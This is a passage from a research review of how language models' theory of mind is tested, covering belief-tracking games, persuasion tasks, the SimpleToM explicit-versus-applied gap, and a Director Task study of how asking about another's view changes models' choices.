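Ackerman built 26 scenarios, grouped into four tasks, by varying who has to answer and who knows, has a belief about or doesn't know what is in the container. In the teammate-knowledge task, the teammate either knows the contents or is mistaken. In the true-versus-false-belief task, the teammate has left the room, and their belief may no longer be correct. The teammate-versus-opponent task tests whether the model helps only its own side. In the self-knowledge task, the model itself has to answer and may have missed a change.

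Ackerman gave the game to 28 language models from seven providers, released from May 2024 onwards. He ran each model on every scenario ten times, with different objects and containers, and tested some both with and without a reasoning trace. Ten people recruited through Slack channels on AI alignment saw each scenario once and did well on all four tasks. Ackerman uses their results only to show that the scenarios are clear and the tasks feasible, and such a small, unusual group can show little more than that.

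Ackerman reports that, without reasoning traces, the most recent models matched people on the tasks about other players, while models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task. The claim about older models is slightly too strong. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both older than GPT-5, scored above 75 per cent on teammate knowledge in Ackerman's follow-up table, where chance is 50 per cent.

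But that score may not reflect much reasoning about beliefs. In the teammate-knowledge task, the teammate who knows is always still in the room and the mistaken one is always outside, so a model could score 100 per cent by telling B whenever B has left. A model using the same rule would score 50 per cent on the true versus false belief task, where B has always left. The more capable models that Ackerman re-tested averaged 89 per cent on teammate knowledge and 64 per cent on true versus false belief, roughly the pattern the rule would produce. GPT-5.2 scored 98 per cent on both, so the rule can't explain its results.

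With reasoning traces, even older models did well on the tasks about others, and the best models were nearly perfect on all four tasks. The largest gain was in withholding information. Without traces, models tended to tell the answerer the contents even when the answerer was an opponent, or a teammate whose belief was already correct. With traces, models also lied to opponents more often, and were better at lying only when the opponent would otherwise have answered correctly.

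#### The self-knowledge failure

No model did notably better than chance on the self-knowledge task without a reasoning trace. In one scenario, C puts an apple in the box, the model's character leaves while the others stay, and the model will later have to say what is in the box. Ackerman counts asking B as correct, because somebody might have changed the contents while the character was away. GPT-5 asked B when it used a reasoning trace, but chose to pass when it didn't. Several capable models scored exactly 50 per cent, which is the score a model gets if it always chooses to pass.

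The scoring makes this result harder to interpret. Asking B guarantees a net half point if B is truthful. Passing earns one point if the apple is still in the box, so its expected score equals the probability that nobody has moved the apple. A player who thinks the apple is probably still there should therefore pass. If asking deducted only a tenth of a point, it would be the better choice for anyone less than 90 per cent sure.

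Two control experiments still suggest that the failure is real. In one, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, including a reminder that things can happen while the model's character is out of the room. With the same payoffs, the capable models' average score on self-knowledge rose from 53 to 92 per cent. In the other, Ackerman kept the story and asked the model whether it knew for certain what the container held. The capable models averaged only 62 per cent, even though this question involved no payoffs. The same models correctly named the teammate's false belief 99.7 per cent of the time.

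#### Adding events and adding changes of belief

Ackerman also made the scenarios harder in two ways. One set added events without adding changes in what anyone knew or believed. Another added such changes. For example, an object moves away and back while B is outside, so B's belief becomes false and then true again. Ackerman compared the second set with scenarios that had the same number of events but fewer such changes.

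Without reasoning traces, the extra events had small and inconsistent effects, while the extra changes lowered scores on tasks about other players. If story length alone had caused the drop, the extra events should have lowered scores too. This is the study's best evidence that the successful models track what others believe, although it doesn't show how. With traces, extra events also lowered scores, apparently because the additional text created more chances for confusion.

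### How much the rules give away

The prompt contains no question about what B believes, but it states that players outside the room are unaware of what happens in it and that players may lie. Two of the three available actions are "tell" and "ask". The prompt then includes the line "I am going to ask B what is in the bag." Like the experimenter's question about Sally, this line singles out one person and one container in the story.

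Ackerman's game calls for an action but is still a prompted test. Ackerman searched about 4.6 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) of public training text for twelve distinctive phrases from the game and found few or no matches for most of them. This makes it less likely that models had memorised the game, but it can still contain hints that models have seen in other text.

A tester could measure the effect of each hint by removing them one at a time. The first to be removed could be the sentence about being unaware, since most readers would assume it anyway. The announcement could say that "one of the players" will have to answer, so that the model has to consider who might need help. Adding other possible actions, such as moving an object or leaving the room, would make telling stand out less.

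### Predicting a move and responding to it

Riemer and colleagues distinguish literal from functional theory of mind. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict another agent's behaviour. They measure it by the distance between the actions a model predicts and the actions the other agent takes, and they allow beliefs, goals or emotions to stand in for actions. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt to the other agent. Its measure is regret, the reward a player missed by not playing as well as possible against that particular partner:

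regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ), summed over the rounds t = 1 to T

Here rₜ is the player's reward in round t, and r*ₜ is the reward from the best possible play. Lower regret is better.

The simplest experiment was 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program that always made the same move. A win was worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player who chose at random would have a regret (the shortfall from the best possible score) of about 1 per round. LLAMA-2 70B Chat predicted the program's next move correctly 92 per cent of the time but had a regret of 0.86. Mixtral 8x7B predicted correctly 97 per cent of the time and had a regret of 0.54. If Mixtral had played the winning reply to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05.

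Putting the model's prediction into the prompt before it moved didn't close the gap. LLAMA-3 70B still had a regret of 0.24 when the prompt contained the program's actual next move. The results were similar in two other matrix games (games whose payoffs fit in a small table), the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, which rewards coordination.

These results are dated, because the models are from 2023 and 2024, apart from a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. That model already behaved differently. Against the one-move program, it had a regret of only 0.07, although it predicted the move correctly 64 per cent of the time. Against a partner that copied its moves, it did very well in the Battle of the Sexes and badly in the other two games. The experiments still show that good prediction doesn't guarantee good play, or the reverse.

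Low regret isn't evidence of theory of mind in this report's sense, though, because a program that always plays rock has no beliefs to track. Riemer and colleagues' comparison program, which kept simple tables of past moves and rewards, had a regret of 0.08. They accept this because they define functional theory of mind by what it achieves and don't require an explicit model of the other agent. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses the term more strictly, for behaviour consistent with holding a model of others' mental states, updating it and using it to make decisions.

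In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) have the model play repeated hide-and-seek with two hiding places. Some opponents are programs that keep a running estimate of what the model will do next. This estimate is something like a belief, and the researchers can read it exactly. They separately score the model's winnings, its predictions and its reports of the opponent's belief.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on good moves improved its winnings in both roles against the opponent it had trained on. Its reports of that opponent's belief were still less accurate than a constant guess of 50 per cent. GPT-5.4 also did worse than the constant guess when it had to infer the belief from past rounds, but it could use the belief when the researchers supplied it. Given the correct belief, it chose the better move in 96 per cent of 54 decisions, up from 67 per cent.

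### When the model has to ask

In MindGames, a persuasion game by Moore and colleagues, the difficulty is getting information about the target. The player has to persuade the target to choose one of three policy proposals, each of which affects three things, such as public trust and the speed of development. The target likes some of these effects, dislikes others, and doesn't know four of the nine facts about the proposals. Two of those four facts will persuade the target, but all four together will make it prefer a different proposal. The player can't lie, so to win, it has to know which facts to leave out.

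The target is a bot that always chooses the best proposal given the facts it has, and reveals what it knows and likes only if the player asks. In the revealed condition, the player can see this information from the start. In the hidden condition, the player has to ask for it, but the standard instructions leave this out.

OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, won 78 per cent of games in the revealed condition, compared with 22 per cent for people. In the hidden condition, people won 29 per cent, while o1-preview's win rate was 11 percentage points lower and not significantly above chance. People asked for everything they needed to know about the target in about 40 per cent of games, and language models did so in at most 23 per cent. Moore and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning "appears cleanly present in humans and absent in LLMs". That overstates how well people did,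 since they lost 71 per cent of their games in the hidden condition and some never won.

Changing the instructions in the hidden condition showed how much a list of actions can give away. When o1-preview had to choose on each turn between disclosing a fact and asking about the target's mental state, it won 80 per cent of games, up from about 20. An example of a successful game raised its score to 60 per cent, but a hint that it might want to ask about preferences made little difference. Each variant had only 20 games. The weaker models also asked more questions, but didn't win more often. So o1-preview could do the planning once asking was a listed option, and a test that used only the list version would have missed its failure to ask unprompted.

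The follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), repeated the bot experiment with o3, a 2025 model. The model won 65 per cent of revealed games and 6 per cent of hidden ones. People then replaced the bot as targets, with assigned preferences and a bonus for choosing well. In the hidden condition, o3 now won 51 per cent of games and human persuaders won 34 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. When the targets had their own preferences, o3 won 43 per cent and human persuaders won 37 per cent.

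Yet o3 asked these role-playing targets only about 0.4 questions per hidden game and gave them far more facts than human persuaders did. The researchers calculated that, after the same conversations, the bot would have made the choice o3 wanted only 2 per cent of the time. Human targets volunteered information, and they could pick the persuader's favourite without losing anything. The samples were small because the researchers had to exclude more than half the games. Still, a test of reasoning about minds can't use success at persuading real people as its measure, because there are too many other ways to succeed. Testing with the bot may instead penalise persuaders who rely on ordinary conversational cooperation.

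### Household tasks and planted beliefs

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu et al., 2026) tests teams of agents on 300 tasks in a simulated house. Each agent has private facts, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in, but only another agent can put it there. Nobody tells the agents who needs to know what. The score depends on whether the objects end up in the right state. Afterwards, each agent answers a separate question about what another agent knows.

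To make sure that agents don't fail simply because they can't carry out a task, the researchers first run it with every agent given all the private facts, and reject it if the agents still fail. Without this check, 51 per cent of the generated tasks were physically impossible. Another check keeps instructions for coordinating out of the private facts. When the researchers relaxed it, the pass rate rose from 26.7 to 43.5 per cent, because agents could follow the instructions without working out what their partners knew.

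On the hard half of the tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, although on average they answered 45 per cent of the questions about knowledge correctly. This comparison exaggerates the gap between acting and answering, because only the task score requires three successes. The average success rate for single attempts was about 5 per cent. The low scores for action also partly reflect how the hard tasks were made, since their generator drew 90 per cent of its examples from tasks that current models had failed. On the standard tasks, Gemini Flash did better at acting than at answering, completing 42.5 per cent of the tasks but answering only 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly.

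Juneja and colleagues examined 40 of the failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In one, an agent revealed the right cabinet only after its partners had used up their messages and put the object in the wrong one. Successes are harder to interpret because, as *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) points out, a plan can happen to fit what several people know.

A test can call for action and still be fully prompted. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tell the model which beliefs to create. The goal might be for Liam to believe the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby. The model moves people and objects between rooms to achieve this, for instance by sending Liam out before moving the machine.

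GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 per cent of these tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, although its results varied more across settings. All six models and the participants were better at creating true beliefs than false ones. The researchers also turned each task into a story with questions. On the 440 false-belief tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 81 per cent of the question versions but only 48 per cent of the action versions. GPT-5 passed 77 per cent of the question versions and 80 per cent of the action versions, and on 74 tasks it succeeded at the action but failed the questions. Acting on a belief is therefore not always harder than answering questions about it. However, the goals name the beliefs, so the study doesn't test whether a model would consider them without being prompted.

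### The incentive as a cue

In most of these games, a player who ignores the other player's mind loses points. This scoring lets the designer determine which action is right, but it also gives the player a reason to think about that mind. In Ackerman's game, a model that plays to win needs to know what B thinks is in the bag to decide whether helping B is worth half a point. The payoff therefore prompts the model to consider B's beliefs, as an experimenter's question would. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 began its reasoning trace by noting that it had to help B answer correctly. It then checked what B had seen, concluded that B already knew, and passed.

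Success in such a game is evidence of goal-driven use, meaning that the model takes a mental state into account when reaching its goal depends on that state. If the rules and the action list don't point to the mental state either, the use is spontaneous.

It isn't evidence of automatic use, because the other player's belief was always relevant. A test for automatic use could work like Jonas's question about the room. The game master would ask the model itself what is in the bag, and the tester would check whether B's mistake makes the answer "apple" more likely.

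The designer can also vary the incentive. In one version, the model might earn points only for listing what each container holds, but could still message B without losing points. If it wrote to B mainly when B was mistaken, it couldn't be doing so to earn points for B's answer. It might still have another incentive, though, because developers train most assistants to be helpful, and a model may try to help B out of habit.

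## Comparing what a model can report with what it uses

A model that makes the wrong move in a game may have misjudged what the other player believes, or it may have judged correctly and then ignored that when choosing its move. Its score doesn't distinguish these failures, but researchers can separate them by asking two kinds of question about the same story. An explicit question is about the mental state itself, such as whether a character knows something. An applied question is about what the character will do, or whether her action was reasonable, and the correct answer depends on what she knows. A model that answers only the explicit question correctly can report what the character knows but hasn't used it. Riemer and colleagues draw a similar contrast between predicting a move and responding to it, but here the model answers questions instead of playing a game.

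### One story and three questions

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, published 1,147 two-sentence stories for this purpose. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions about the story, each with two options:

1. **Awareness:** Is Mary likely to know about the mould? No, because she can't see into the can.
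2. **Behaviour:** Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? She will pay, since she can't report mould she doesn't know about.
3. **Judgment:** Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? Yes. It would be unreasonable only if she had known.

The first question is explicit and the other two are applied.

Many earlier datasets state that a character "sees" or "does not notice" something. A model can get the right answer by matching "does not notice" to "unaware". Such words also signal that perception matters, much as the experimenter's question draws attention to Sally. Gu and colleagues left these words out of their stories, so the model has to rely on general knowledge, such as the fact that people can't see through a Pringles can. Their stories cover ten kinds of situation, including second-hand goods with hidden faults, locked phones and misconduct that nobody witnessed.

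Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories, and the researchers kept those that passed every check by three human annotators. One check was whether the character would take the "unaware" action only if she was unaware. If Mary would buy the chips even if she knew about the mould, buying them would not show whether she knew.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50. The first five rows come from Gu and colleagues, who added newer models to their results after 2024. The last two come from *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which used 297 of the stories and reported a single score for the two applied questions.

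| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment | Both applied questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 | 32.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 | 46.0 |
| o1-preview (2024) | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 | 71.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 69.8 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 | 52.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna (2026) | 87.2 | – | – | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 90.2 | – | – | 55.4 |

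The judgment scores of 15 and 25 per cent are too low to come from guessing. These models usually answered as though Mary knew about the mould. GPT-4o's reasoning about another story shows how this can happen. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. When told to think step by step, GPT-4o considered what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake inside. It predicted a call to animal control, although nothing in the story gives the neighbour a reason to suspect a snake.

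Rewording the judgment question didn't help much. Gu and colleagues tried this on three models, and none scored above 30 per cent with any version. People did well on all three questions, although that comparison covers only 50 stories.

The two 2026 models still did much worse on applied questions. But both are smaller models, and Chung and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Luna at low effort and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its reasoning switched off, so these scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026. The older models didn't improve steadily either. GPT-5 did worse on both applied questions than o1-preview, released a year earlier.

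### The explicit-to-applied gap

Prajvi Saxena, Sabine Janzen and Wolfgang Maaß reduce the comparison to one number in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*:

explicit-to-applied gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, answered 99.4 per cent of their awareness questions correctly, 28.9 per cent of the behaviour questions and 26.2 per cent of the judgment questions. Each story has one question of each kind, so its accuracy on applied questions is the average of the last two figures, 27.5 per cent. The gap is 99.4 − 27.5 = 71.9 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives 70.5, because it leaves out judgment.)

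An overall score hides this gap. Llama averaged 51.5 per cent across the three kinds of question, about what random guessing would score. But guessing would score about 50 per cent on each kind, while Llama was almost perfect on one and far below chance on the other two. Averaging the two kinds of applied question can also hide a difference. GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 36.4 per cent on them together, but 69.6 on behaviour and 3.1 on judgment.

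The averages also give a minimum share of stories in which the model gave the right answer about awareness but didn't use it. Llama was right about awareness in 99.4 per cent of stories and about behaviour in 28.9 per cent, so it was right about awareness and wrong about behaviour in at least 70.5 per cent. A tester with the individual answers can count these stories directly.

The size of the gap depends on the testing method as well as the model. In Gu and colleagues' results, Llama-3.1-8B scored 88.1 on awareness, 38.5 on behaviour and 54.6 on judgment, a gap of about 42 points, compared with 72 in Saxena and colleagues' results. Gu and colleagues had models reply with the letter of an option, while Saxena and colleagues calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer and took the most probable one. That may explain part of the difference, and it means that gaps from separate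 studies aren't directly comparable.

The gap between explicit and applied scores can be small because a model does badly on both. On OpenToM, a set of longer stories, GPT-oss-20B scored only 35.1 per cent on the explicit questions and 35.9 per cent on the applied ones.

Another weakness of SimpleToM is that the main character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answers "no" to the awareness question scores 100 per cent. This may be why Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8 on awareness while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1. By contrast, OpenJev-0.6B, a tiny model that Chung and colleagues tested, scored 3.7 on awareness and 83.5 on the applied questions. It is unlikely to have predicted behaviour from knowledge that it almost never attributed correctly. It probably favoured certain answers regardless of the story.

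Gu and colleagues chose unaware characters for the same reason that Sally's belief has to be false. That justifies including such stories, but not leaving out true-belief controls. In one such control, Mary could watch a worker put mouldy chips in the can. If a model still predicted that she would pay without comment, it would be giving the same answer whether or not she knew about the mould.

### What narrows the gap

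The most direct way to help the model is to remind it, by placing the awareness question and the model's own answer before the applied question. Saxena and colleagues compared this reminder with two other kinds of help. One was a solved example, which was another question from the same family of scenarios with its correct answer. The other was a brief weight update, in which they trained a small set of added parameters on that solved question for three steps, then reset them before the next test question. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly.

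| Help given | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 26.2 |
| Reminder | 63.2 | 34.0 |
| Solved example | 66.0 | 14.0 |
| Weight update | 37.1 | 26.4 |
| Reminder and weight update | 69.7 | 33.7 |

The reminder and the solved example both more than doubled the behaviour score. But the solved example cut the judgment score almost in half, and it also reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's from 74.0 to 45.4 per cent. The example was always a behaviour question, so the models may have learned from it a way of answering that doesn't suit judgment questions. GPT-oss-20B's judgment score rose from 3.1 to 26.8 per cent, still well below chance.

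Larger models gained more from a reminder. In Gu and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent on behaviour and from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent on judgment. GPT-4o's score rose to 82.8 per cent on behaviour but only to 42.2 per cent on judgment.

General advice helped less than specific advice. A standing instruction to consider everyone's mental state lowered GPT-4o's behaviour score slightly, to 47.3 per cent. An instruction to think step by step raised it to 62.8, and raised judgment to 39.2. Adding a sentence that told the model to think about what each person is or isn't aware of raised behaviour to 87.4 and judgment to 86.7. With the reminder as well, the scores were 93.5 and 94.7. Gu (2024) argues in *Applying theory of mind* that a robust model should do well on these stories without any such help.

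More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 0.648 with reasoning and 0.705 without it on ToMATO, another theory-of-mind test. Limiting the length of reasoning models' reasoning improved their results.

### Missing ability or unused ability

Saxena and colleagues give two possible explanations for the gap. The model may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from what Mary knows to what she will do, or it may be capable of that reasoning but not do it reliably in an ordinary test. Developers need to build the ability if it is missing, but a better prompt might be enough if the model already has it.

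A model may improve after a hint because it had an ability it wasn't using, or because the hint supplied the part it lacked. Reminding the model that Mary is unaware also tells it that her awareness is relevant, so a model that could never have worked out for itself which fact mattered would still improve.

An experiment by Chung and colleagues shows that a reminder may help a model even when it contains little information about the particular story. They tested Jev, a model that chooses among supplied answers rather than writing text, on 200 SimpleToM behaviour questions. Jev scored 65.0 per cent unaided, 80.5 when the prompt also contained the awareness question with no answer, and 88.5 when it contained Jev's own answer too. When they replaced Jev's own answer with "no" every time, it made the same 200 choices, so its gain didn't depend on working out what each character knew.

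Solved examples and weight updates have a similar problem, because both show the model what a correct answer looks like. Saxena and colleagues accept this and conclude that recovery shows the ordinary test understates what a model can achieve, but doesn't show that the model already had all the knowledge it needed.

A model may still have an ability even if a weight update fails to recover it. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 40.5 per cent on OpenToM both before and after an update, but 60.4 per cent when given solved examples.

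The best evidence for unused ability is probably GPT-4o's rise on judgment, from 39.2 to 86.7 per cent, when the researchers added the sentence about awareness to the instruction to think step by step. The added sentence doesn't specify who is unaware or what follows from it, so GPT-4o had to work that out. But mentioning awareness suggests that somebody may lack it, and in these stories the main character always does. The same experiment with a mixture of aware and unaware characters would be more convincing, because a model could no longer improve just by assuming that the character is unaware.

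The two explanations also depend on what counts as theory of mind. If it includes noticing when someone's knowledge matters, then a model that needs a reminder lacks part of the ability, however well it reasons afterwards. Tests of spontaneous use are meant to measure that noticing, so the relevant score is the one without help, whichever explanation is right.

### Thinking for Doing

In an earlier test, models had to choose whom to help instead of making a prediction about a character. *How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (Zhou, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) adapted about 500 stories from ToMi, a set of computer-generated Sally-Anne stories. In one, Owen leaves while a suit is in a cupboard, and Nathan then moves it to a basket. In ToMi, the model has to predict where Owen will look for the suit. In the new task, called Thinking for Doing, the model has to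 choose which man it would help most by providing information. Both men plan to use the suit soon, so the model can't simply choose the one who needs it. The answer is Owen, because Nathan already knows where the suit is.

Zhou and colleagues describe the difference using two probabilities. An ordinary test measures P(I | O, T_I), the probability that the model gives an inference I from its observations O when the task T_I calls for that inference. Thinking for Doing measures P(A | O, T_A), the probability that the model chooses an action A when the task T_A calls only for an action. The model still has to infer Owen's belief, but without being told to.

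GPT-4 scored 93 per cent on the original questions and 50 per cent on the new task. The larger of two PaLM 2 models from Google fell from 87 to 30, and people fell from 100 to 90. Part of the drop is because the new task has more answer options, so guessing would score only 26 per cent, compared with 50 on the original questions. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 100, GPT-4 still fell from 86 to 32. These are 2023 models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

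The researchers then gave the models different hints. Telling them that the useful information concerned an object's location, or that Owen would look in the cupboard, improved the scores considerably. Spelling out background assumptions, such as that both containers are in the same room, made little difference. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models' main difficulty was finding the relevant inference among all those they could have drawn from the story.

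They also wrote a prompt, Foresee and Reflect, which instructs the model to predict what might happen next and then consider which action would help with any difficulties. The prompt doesn't mention Owen's belief, but it raised GPT-4's score from 50 to 71 per cent. This is better evidence that GPT-4 had an ability it wasn't using than a gain from the hint about the cupboard, because that hint gives the model the inference.

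Zhou and colleagues didn't release their dataset, but *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (2025) describes a public reconstruction, whose script searches ToMi stories for words such as "entered", "moved" and "exited". The model's input contains the same words, so the model might be able to choose the right person by checking who left before the object moved.

### An applied question is still a question

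SimpleToM and Thinking for Doing are both less prompted than the Sally-Anne task, but they still contain cues. SimpleToM's behaviour question asks what Mary will do without mentioning knowledge, but it is hard to answer without considering what she knows. The options add another hint, because "report the mould" makes sense only if she is aware of it. The story is also so short that the mould must matter somehow. Thinking for Doing doesn't single out one character, but asking who would benefit from information suggests that somebody lacks it.

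A high score on applied questions therefore shows that a model can use a belief the question doesn't mention, at least when the task is to predict or help a person, but not that it would consider that belief while doing something else. A low score is a warning sign, because a model that overlooks Mary's ignorance when asked about Mary may well overlook it when nobody mentions her. But GPT-5 passed some of Slater and colleagues' action tasks after failing the matching questions, so the tester still has to check how the model acts.

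Gu and colleagues describe a situation that could become an unprompted test. Matt, a professional athlete, regularly eats at a burger restaurant, and his AI assistant has read complaints that the burgers contain a growth hormone. If the assistant assumes Matt knows this too, it may not warn him, and he could fail a drug test. In a test based on this story, Matt could ask the assistant to book his usual table. As with Marta, the tester would compare the reply with the one given when Matt has already read the complaints. The tester would use a separate conversation to ask the assistant whether Matt knows about the hormone.

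## Measuring how a question about a mind changes the next action

Many tests ask a model what another person can see or know, then ask it in the same prompt to act for that person. When the model answers correctly but acts wrongly, testers usually conclude that it can work out the other person's view but fails to use it. This assumes that the model would have acted the same way if it hadn't been asked the question first.

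Asking people whether they will do something can change whether they do it. A question about a mind might likewise lead a model to misread the request that follows, and the tester would then have caused the error. A correct action is also hard to interpret, because the tester doesn't know whether the model would have taken it without the earlier question.

To find out, the tester needs a no-question baseline, which is the same test with only the question about the mental state removed. The comparison is a subtraction:

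effect of the question = rate of an action with the question − rate without it

### The Director Task in people

The clearest measurements of this effect come from versions of the Director Task, which Boaz Keysar and colleagues described in 2000. A participant and a director sit on opposite sides of a grid of slots. Some slots are blocked on the director's side, so only the participant can see the objects in them. The participant learns beforehand that these hidden objects don't count. The director then asks for "the small candle". The smallest candle is in a blocked slot, so she must mean a bigger one. Psychologists call reaching for the smallest candle an egocentric error.

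Adults still make this error. In a 2004 study by Nicholas Epley and colleagues, adults reached for the hidden object 24 per cent of the time, and children of about six 52 per cent. Adults also make more errors when they follow a director than when they follow a rule that excludes the same objects, so the difficulty isn't only remembering which slots to avoid.

The director's request doesn't mention what she can see, but the participant has to consider her view to carry out the request. The task is therefore useful for studying spontaneous reasoning, as long as the tester doesn't ask about her view.

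### Two prompts that differ in one question

In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave a version of the task to vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Each image shows three or four numbered cubes on a table, with a director facing the model from the far side. An opaque partition hides one cube from the director. In the 160 main scenes, the hidden cube is always the largest.

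The prompt contains a description of the scene, the rule that the director can see a block only if nothing stands in the way, and a question about which numbered blocks the director can see. It then gives the director's instruction to "move the largest block" and the question, "Which number will you move?" The expected answer is the largest block that the director can see. The baseline version omits the question about the director's view and its field in the reply format, but is otherwise identical, character for character.

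Each model replied five times to each scene, giving 800 replies per model for each version. The testers ran the versions they wanted to compare at the same time, in random order, because the same prompt gave different results on different occasions. GPT-6-Sol chose the hidden block between 384 and 449 times out of 800, a range of about 8 percentage points. A tester who compared old results with new ones could therefore find an effect of that size where none exists.

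The table shows how often each model chose the hidden block, as a percentage of its replies.

| Model | Without the question | With the question | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 3.6 | 91.9 | +88.3 (85.3 to 91.2) |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.8 | 82.1 | +77.4 (73.3 to 81.4) |
| GPT-6-Sol | 6.5 | 52.5 | +46.0 (41.4 to 50.6) |
| GPT-6-Luna | 37.3 | 78.3 | +41.0 (35.2 to 46.9) |
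| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9 | 41.8 | +16.9 (11.8 to 22.0) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0 | 13.8 | +11.8 (8.8 to 14.8) |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2.0 | 13.8 | +11.8 (9.1 to 14.4) |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8 | 20.4 | −0.4 (−3.1 to 2.3) |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | −0.6 (−2.1 to 0.8) |

Asking what the director could see made seven of the nine models more likely to choose the block she couldn't see. The researchers detected no change in the other two. They gave a tenth model, GPT-6 Astra, only the version with the question, and it chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies (0.25%). There is no baseline for this model, but the question can have raised its rate by at most 0.25 percentage points.

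### Working through one model's counts

GPT-5.6-Terra shows how much a baseline can change the conclusion. The calculation runs as follows:

1. With the question, it chose the hidden block in 735 of 800 replies, or 91.9 per cent.
2. Without the question, it did so in 29 of 800, or 3.6 per cent.
3. The difference is 88.3 percentage points.
4. The 95 per cent interval runs from 85.3 to 91.2 points, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

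Five replies to the same scene tend to resemble each other, and the interval accounts for this. Treating all 1,600 replies as independent would give an interval of about 86.0 to 90.5, which is too narrow.

Without the question, Terra chose the largest block visible to the director in 90.8 per cent of replies. In a separate batch with the question, it reported the director's view correctly in 733 of 800 replies, but in 663 of those it then chose the hidden block. A tester who ran only the version with the question could wrongly conclude that Terra nearly always fails to act on the director's view, whether or not it is asked to report it.

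Even in the baseline, without the question, GPT-6-Luna chose the hidden block in 298 of 800 replies. About half of these errors, 152, came from the 40 scenes where the hidden block also had the highest number painted on it, although those were only a quarter of the scenes. Luna may sometimes have taken "the largest block" to mean the block with the largest number. That would be a mistake about the wording rather than about the director, and the overall error rate doesn't distinguish these two kinds of mistake.

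The baseline also contains cues, since it still describes the partition and explains when the director can see a block. Terra's good result therefore shows what it does when nobody asks about the director's view, but not what it would do if the prompt never mentioned that view. A tester could remove the explanation too in a separate comparison.

### What the controls rule out

Guo and colleagues think that asking about the director's view first changes how the model reads the request. "The largest block" could mean the largest one the director sees or the largest one the model sees. After the question about the director, the model may take "Which number will you move?" to be about its own view instead. The researchers compare this with a survey finding that people asked about their relationship and then about their life as a whole may leave the relationship out of the second answer because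 they have already covered it.

The researchers tested several other explanations. One was that any extra question might distract a model, so they replaced the question about the director with "How many blocks are on the table?" This changed hidden-block choices by at most 5.4 points in the five GPT models that received it, but reduced Qwen's by 15.3 points.

To test whether stating the director's view in the prompt would have the same effect as asking about it, the researchers gave four models a sentence listing the blocks the director could see, with no question. Asking the question raised hidden-block choices by 28 to 87 points more than this sentence did. But the sentence alone still raised GPT-6-Sol's hidden-block choices by 20.8 points, so the information accounts for part of the effect in that model.

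The position of the question mattered less than one might expect. Three GPT models still chose the hidden block more often when the question came after the request (by 19 to 63 points) or in an earlier turn of the conversation (by 28 to 95 points). Qwen's choices shifted in opposite directions in these two versions. The survey comparison fits less well when the question comes after the request, because the model chooses a block before answering anything about the director, although it has already read the whole prompt.

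The best evidence for the researchers' explanation comes from changing the request. When the prompt asked which block the director meant, instead of which block the model would move, the question about her view raised hidden-block choices by at most 3.6 points. The models were about equally accurate about her view in both versions, so they hadn't become worse at judging what she could see. Asking "Which number does the director want you to move?" also reduced hidden-block choices on all six GPT models, by 12 to 76 points, while asking "Which number is on the block that you will move?" increased them on four.

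Even so, the explanation is incomplete, because GPT-6-Luna still chose the hidden block in 63 per cent of replies when the request named what the director wanted. The wording of the question about the director's mind also matters. When the researchers asked which blocks she *knows* are on the table, instead of which she can see, Terra's hidden-block choices fell from 92 to 6 per cent. A tester who found that asking about sight worsens a model's choices therefore couldn't assume that asking about knowledge does the same.

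### The same wrong choice for different reasons

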